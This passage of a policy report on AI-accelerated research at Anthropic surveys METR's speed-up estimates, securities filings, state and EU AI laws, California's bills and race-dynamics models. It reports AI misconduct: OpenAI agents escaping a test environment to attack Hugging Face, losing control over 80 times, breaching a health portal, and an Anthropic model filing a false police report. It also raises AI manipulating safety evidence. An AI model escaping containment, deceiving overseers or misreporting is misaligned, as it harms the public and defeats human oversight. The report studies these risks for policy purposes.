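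They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. For the first question, they relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They dated unreleased models by the day most employees could start using them. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

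The unreleased models affect the result a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could explain the results as a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. He considers that explanation untenable once the internal models are included.

The table collects the published estimates.

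| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Less than 2 times |
| METR, from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
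| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress and so exaggerated the later increase, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

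The overall judgment was not unanimous, and it applies to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer or language model can grade. Progress on messier work might be slower. On the other hand, METR drew on evidence it could not publish, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

#### How much of the speed-up was due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the increase. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest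 factor.

The 80% figure matters because Anthropic worded its baseline as the pace of progress it would expect without AI. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate. The current pace is only about 1.6 times that. On this reading, progress would have to reach about 2.36 times the old rate to count as a doubling. Someone who uses the old rate as the baseline could say that the pace has already doubled, or very nearly. The answer therefore depends on the baseline, which only Anthropic chooses.

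The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

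Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the evidence about AI's role. According to Brinsa, METR noted that the published report left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

### The share-offering filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, so it had to tell investors about its risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions.

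| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to being able to replace the research staff.

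These statements are compatible because the acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across models, so a company can meet it without a single model that could do its researchers' jobs. The test also lets Anthropic act on what it expects, which is sensible because, as the company told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score, for example, reflects research that finished months earlier. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by July 15, almost four months passed before it said so, which at double speed is enough time for nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

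The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them.

Anthropic has incentives both to make the determination and to delay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the first filing to mean that automating research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. That gives it a reason to delay a finding that might slow this work. But investors can sue a company for omitting a serious risk from such a filing, and they have much less reason to sue it for overstating one. The determination may therefore be partly a legal precaution.

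### What the crossing required

The policy does not require Anthropic to pause or slow down once it meets the threshold. Anthropic plans to respond in several other ways:

- It will carry out ambitious security research aimed at keeping out the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It calls this having "eyes on everything".
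- It will systematically assess how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their internal workings.
- It will improve its internal testing until its own staff are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bounty program.
- It will publish its progress on these measures in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

The policy sets no deadline for any of this. Anthropic publishes more concrete goals in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It has also agreed to try out a waiting period before using new models in research, but this is not part of the policy either.

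Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far stricter. It says developers should make a strong argument that using or stealing a model will not make even attackers backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should argue the same about their own employees, including the chief executive. They should also show that their models have not acquired dangerous goals. Because AI may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, they should account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

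Some of the firmer duties apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes have crossed the threshold. For example, a heavily redacted Risk Report needs an outside review if it covers such a model. It is unclear whether this duty applies to any current model, because Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold based on its overall pace and did not think Mythos 5.2 had met it. METR had by then reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but a full review under the policy has to cover every section.

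Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Both promises depend on evidence about rivals that the company probably can't get. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it leaves that decision entirely to its executives.

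Little had visibly changed two days after the determination. According to Zinner, Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, continuing to assess the data, and promising further reports. It had not posted a separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The news appeared in a financial document, so people following the company's safety publications could have missed it.

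### The dispute over when it happened

Some readers of METR's assessment thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold before it said so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on November 6 that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She used the old rate of progress as the baseline, so METR's estimate of about two was enough to meet the threshold. Her conclusion doesn't follow from the published figures if the baseline includes the non-AI improvements of 2025.

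Her larger argument is that doubling the pace of progress requires a much greater speed-up in the researchers' work. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, since computation is not growing any faster. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase by the square of two to three, or 4 to 9 times. In general, if algorithms must improve s times as fast and labor's share of the work is a, the necessary increase in labor is

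s^(1/a).

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement takes more work, while the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace.

These figures depend heavily on the share assumed for labor. If that share were two-thirds instead of a half, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5. If it were one-third, the range would rise to between 8 and 27. Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Employees can also be much faster at their own tasks and still have to wait for a training run to finish.

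Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the report but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The published data cover one year at one company and mostly concern tasks that are easy to grade, so they are a weak basis for projecting another year of compounding growth. They are still a good reason to want to see the redacted analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the growth can continue.

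Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to METR's findings on social media. Brinsa quotes him as writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up.

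His second reason has some merit, since publishing methods that speed up research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and a government body could examine the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

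## Enforcing limits by law

When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold, its own executives decided what would follow. A law can take away some of that discretion, and legislators have tried three designs. The first requires a company to publish its thresholds and keep to them, and three American states had enacted such laws by December 2026. The second lets a public body set the thresholds or overrule the company's, and the European Union had a version of this by the same date. The third bans a capability outright, and it existed only in bills.

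### Making companies keep their own thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply as a result, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

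The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The casualty and damage figures are far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, so a company whose thresholds address only harms that meet OpenAI's bar may leave out some that California considers catastrophic.

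The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. The law in effect uses a fixed baseline, so a company can't excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same help.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same definition and cover the same companies. New York's law was originally rather different, but IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's. The table relies mainly on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

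| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
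| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states and have little reason to run a separate version elsewhere. For most of 2026, however, only California's law set that standard.

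The state laws require little verification. California receives reports and its attorney general can sue, but the state does not require companies to be audited. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two states. That audit covers only compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly without considering whether the thresholds were in the right place.

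The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it applies to. A company that only just meets the revenue test takes in that much in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion in annual revenue does so in under eleven minutes. A court might count many violations, but a company that expected to make $100 million by releasing a model a month early would have to expect a hundred maximum fines to cancel the gain. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the bill's passage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

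Another late change limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, is not known to have injured anyone. A duty to report it would probably have depended on a different category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualified, and a reporting rule meant to give early warning should not leave a case like this in doubt.

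The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors also support mandatory transparency, but they think California still needs better evaluators, fuller incident reports and a way to deal with AI systems that build their own successors.

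### Can a company escape by weakening its framework?

Under SB 53 a company can lower its future obligations almost at will. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state doesn't have to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum level for any threshold. The framework must still describe the company's approach to thresholds and safeguards, so the company can't delete its thresholds, but it can change them so that its next model falls below them.

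Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, just as the standard took effect, and published its reasons. SB 53 was not yet law, but it would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published those reasons.

A company that has already broken its framework is in a worse position, because the law requires it to comply with the framework and nothing in the law suggests that a later rewrite excuses an earlier breach. The California Legislature's summary of the bill lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a penalty. Suppose a company promises in its framework to filter all traffic for weapons-related requests, then discovers that a group of users went unfiltered for months. It could drop the promise but would still be exposed to a penalty for those months.

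The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. A company that justified a looser threshold by citing new safety evidence that doesn't exist would risk breaking this rule. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and experts disagree so much on this subject that a company can usually find a reasonable argument for the change it wants.

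The larger problem is that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to use the vague wording that SaferAI's study marked down, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model within three months. The risk of bad publicity counters this incentive, since journalists and customers can read the justification. A legislature could add to that pressure by requiring notice before a company loosens a threshold, and by applying the old threshold to any model already in training.

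### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets a court order someone to stop endangering the community.

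Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. He says the company had removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested under strict control. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

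The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a judge can order a company to change how it tests models, which may matter more than a fine. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so 400 misled customers would be enough to reach SB 53's $1 million.

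The case also affects companies' incentives to weaken their frameworks. If Bonta wins on the ground that OpenAI misled the public, other companies will know that their safety promises can be used against them even under laws other than SB 53. Some will take more care to keep their promises, but others will make fewer. The nuisance claim doesn't discourage promises in this way, because it concerns the danger itself, whatever the company promised. But under nuisance law, a developer has little idea in advance how strong its safeguards need to be, and a court ruling could take years.

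Four days earlier, advocacy groups including Public Citizen had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. They face a harder task than Bonta because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry under a statute that legislators wrote for unfair business practices.

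### Letting a regulator overrule the company

The EU AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on what a company writes in its framework. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They describe the safeguards for each tier, leave a safety margin, and don't go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable by their own stated criteria.

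The company therefore still drafts its thresholds, but it must convince a regulator that they are good enough. The "measurable" standard is demanding, because the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use for weapons and cyberattacks contain no probabilities. A company might meet it by tying each tier to particular test results, a practice Anthropic dropped in 2024.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with the equivalent of $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's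 maximum for one violation.

A company that weakened its framework would gain much less under this system than under SB 53. The AI Office could find that the company had followed the new version but still failed to reduce the risk. But to do so, the office needs staff who can judge whether a threshold is in the wrong place, based on evidence on which even METR and Anthropic disagree. The law doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the model may already be in wide use while the office is still examining the evidence. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the law.

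Incident reporting is a weak point in Europe too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on how regulators read the definition of a serious incident. That definition is based on harms such as death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

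### California's bills of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would move the state toward the European design and in some ways beyond it. Bonta is a sponsor of both.

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. It would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Companies would have to assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the state would assign the evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Anthropic can end METR's access at will, but a company could not do this with state-assigned evaluators.

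SB 27 would slow AI research directly. It has two main mechanisms, both starting on April 1, 2027:

- A cap on the share of its computation that a company may spend on frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A delay after a model's weights last changed, during which the company may train, test and sell the model but may not use it to automate AI research.

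Both would apply to companies that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the delay blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computation go to safety.

Neither mechanism is a capability threshold. The cap would apply whether or not a company's models had become dangerous, so the state would not have to prove that they had. But it would limit only the share of computation used for research, so a company that doubled its total computation could also double the amount it used for research. The cap would also favor companies with many customers. Under a 40% cap, a company with 100 units of computation could use 40 for research, while a rival with 50 could use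 only 20.

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed critique so far, although it supports the bill and has advised one of its co-sponsors. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

#### The loophole below 10²⁵ FLOP

Lifland and colleagues' main concern is that the cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could train a smaller model with the newest methods and use it for research immediately. They think algorithms are already improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that companies could use under a delay of several months.

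Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to check this roughly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can match one from L months earlier that used up to

10²⁵ × g^(L / 12).

Ho's best guess for g was 10. If algorithms now improve at twice that pace, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they might, g is 10², or 100. The table shows the largest older model that an exempt new model could match.

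| Delay | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 months | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 12 months | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

With the slower rate and a three-month delay, the exempt model would match only models barely above the threshold, so companies would lose a lot by relying on it. With the faster rate and a six-month delay, it would match a model ten times its size. The exemption is therefore a concern if progress is fast, or if companies build small models specialized for research, where distillation may save more. A longer delay also makes the loophole more attractive, because the permitted large models are older, so legislators who lengthened the delay in response to weak results could push more research onto exempt models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

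The $1 billion test has a similar gap, because it counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could move enough research to smaller models to escape the cap. Or it could let a start-up that neither limit covers do research with the company's newest models, and benefit from the results.

#### Verification and fines

Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computation, but independent verification of those reports would begin on October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can handle would double five times in those eighteen months. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, verification would begin after the period the bill is meant to slow.

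Self-reporting is especially weak here because the bill lets each company choose how to count its operations. A company with several kinds of chips could choose the counting method, and assign chips to tasks, to make its research share look as small as possible. If legislators make only one change in the two-year session that starts in January, earlier audits with a common counting method would probably do more than a stricter cap, because no one can enforce a cap without a way to measure compliance.

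The fine would be up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The percentage is blank as well, and most of the deterrent depends on it. At $1 million a day, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $365 million for exceeding the cap for a year, about 0.7% of its revenue. If the percentage were 0.1%, the fine would be up to $50 million a day, and the company could owe its entire annual revenue after 1,000 days. Only the attorney general could seek the fines, and the bill has no criminal penalties.

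Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor implementation to support anything like SB 27. An OpenAI employee he quotes likes AB 1 but has doubts about caps on the share of computation. Neither bill had become law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the new session begins in earnest only on January 4, 2027, less than three months before SB 27's first deadline.

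### Microsoft's graduated limits

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a middle course between a ban and a regulator that reviews companies' thresholds. Governments would run mandatory tests on the most advanced models before release. They would also set graduated limits on autonomous AI research. People could still direct research with AI's help, but safeguards and limits would tighten as the systems became more autonomous, capable and risky. Legislators would give officials the necessary powers in advance. Officials would start by demanding information, tests and monitoring, and could go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power.

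This has the form of an if-then commitment made by the government. Passing the powers into law before anyone needs them avoids a long debate in an emergency. Unlike SB 27's cap, the scheme would also place little burden on a company whose AI systems remained closely supervised.

It depends on distinguishing supervised research from autonomous research, which is difficult in practice. Suppose an agent proposes a hundred experiments a day and a researcher approves each one after ten seconds. The researcher has, in a sense, directed every experiment, but has spent less than 17 minutes a day on them. Microsoft's definition of the danger depends on the absence of "meaningful human oversight", so a regulator would have to specify how many minutes or what kind of review would make oversight meaningful. Microsoft develops AI and sells computing power to other developers, so it has a commercial interest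 in where those boundaries are set.

### Banning a capability

The simplest legal limit is a ban on development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The package of bills that California senators introduced in December also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

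Under a ban, a company can't weaken the limit by rewriting its own framework. A ban also suits a danger that no safeguard could contain, where a rule requiring adequate safeguards would only lead to argument. But compliance is hard to verify, because a developer may already have broken the law by the time there is a model to test. To address this, legislators can ban earlier signs of the capability, as the federal bill does with its precursor traits, but the earlier the sign, the more existing systems have it. This is the objection in Reason's title.

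A ban can also discourage testing. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model has to follow its framework under SB 53, but under a ban it has produced evidence that it committed an offense. Unless the law also requires thorough tests by outsiders, the company's safest legal course is to test less, because a brief test would often let it say honestly that it had found nothing.

Penalties are also hard to set. If a company expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, no fine it could pay would outweigh the expected gain, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe comes too late. A ban therefore needs inspectors who can intervene during training, and probably personal liability for executives. A ban on a method that leaves records, such as letting agents run training experiments without approval, would be easier to enforce than a ban on a level of ability.

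### The case against these laws

The oldest complaint about these laws is that they are vague. When SB 53 was still a bill, Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quoted Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards". Both criticisms can be true of a law that requires a lot of paperwork without specifying what result counts as safe, although adding a measurable standard would make the law more prescriptive. The complaint about vagueness is stronger against SB 27, whose definition of the research delay even Lifland and colleagues find somewhat vague. It is strongest against the bans, because a developer that misreads a definition could lose its whole product.

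Cost is a weaker objection to the laws now in force, since they exempt companies with under $500 million in revenue and mostly require larger ones to write down what they already do. Testing and auditing cost more, but still far less than training a frontier model. SB 27 is different because it is meant to slow research, which would delay products, including some that might save lives. Critics also say that rules for the largest developers entrench them. Mowshowitz replies that these bills restrict only those developers, which would put them at a disadvantage.

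#### Federal pre-emption

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that differing state laws are costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace them. So far the states have largely copied one another, which weakens the argument. All three also let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict. AB 1 and SB 27 would strengthen the argument by giving California a different compute threshold and a research cap that no other state has.

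President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to limit state AI laws it considers onerous. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but the administration can challenge the law in court. In August, KPMG considered it unclear whether the administration would do so. A federal statute could override state laws, and Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would set up a federal framework and block state laws on AI model development for three years. A strong framework would cover every state and spare companies duplicate rules. Whether that is worth blocking state laws depends on what the framework requires, because a weak one would remove the only binding thresholds in the country.

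The president could also veto stricter federal laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration wants light regulation, and he hopes the possibility of a veto will produce a modest compromise. The likely veto is one reason supporters of pacing have turned to California.

#### Foreign rivals

The state laws apply to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a foreign company that sells its models there has the same duties as an American one. For transparency rules, this addresses much of the worry that American companies will fall behind foreign competitors. Publishing a framework takes little time from research, and companies can redact trade secrets.

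It doesn't resolve the worry about SB 27 or a ban. California could fine a Chinese company for what it sells in Los Angeles, but checking how that company divides its computation in Shanghai would be very hard. A cap would bind American laboratories first and perhaps only them. If the United States leads by several months, a delay of two or three months would use up much of that lead, and a year's delay could use up all of it. Supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if the leader loses control of its own systems, or that a law at home makes an American offer to negotiate more credible. Both replies depend on rivals eventually slowing down too, which no state legislature can force them to do.

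## Agreement among competing companies

Where no law sets a limit, a company that adopts one voluntarily may lose ground to competitors that don't. A company may therefore race even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading American developers as stuck in this position.

### Why a limit is hard to keep alone

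Suppose companies A and B have each promised to hold back any model above a certain capability threshold. Each can keep the promise or race ahead. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. A promise to hold is not enough on its own, because each company still gains by breaking it.

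Early detection can remove that gain. Suppose the agreement lasts a year, and each company will start racing as soon as it catches the other doing so. If B notices A's breach after a fraction d of the year, A earns at the rate of 4 until then and at the rate of 1 afterwards, which comes to

4d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 3d.

This is less than 3 if d is below two-thirds, so A has no reason to cheat if B would notice within eight months. If B would notice at once, cheating is worth only 1.

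Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a company still loses by holding while its rival races. Each company needs some confidence that the other will hold. With these payoffs, holding is the better bet if the probability that the rival holds is above

d / (2 × (1 − d)).

If detection takes three months, the company needs only a one-in-six chance. At six months it needs a one-in-two chance, and at eight months it needs certainty. Companies that can check on each other quickly therefore need much less trust.

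The calculation assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once caught. An AI company might keep its advantage, because it can use its new model to help build the next one. If A went on earning 2 instead of 1 after B noticed, B would have to notice within six months rather than eight.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

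A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would rather lose if

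s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only Δ / e. It must take more risk if its lead is narrower or its rival is more hostile. With n teams, the safety level is c / (1 + (n − 1)e) if each team knows only its own capability, and μ / (ne) if none knows even that. In all three cases, the safety level can't exceed 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

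| Teams | Hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra hostility usually make the race more dangerous. But if the teams are barely hostile and each knows only its own capabilities, an additional team can lower the risk slightly, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions without losing.

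Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk too, which the researchers found surprising. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to win. In the two-company game, by contrast, knowing whether a rival has kept its promise helps a company keep its own, which protects the agreement. The results differ because teams in the race model choose once and can't respond to what the others do. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company is complying without revealing how advanced its models are.

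The model is very simple. It has a single winner and treats safety purely as a cost, although some customers will pay for a safer product. But its conclusion about narrow leads fits the industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

### Anthropic's conditional promises

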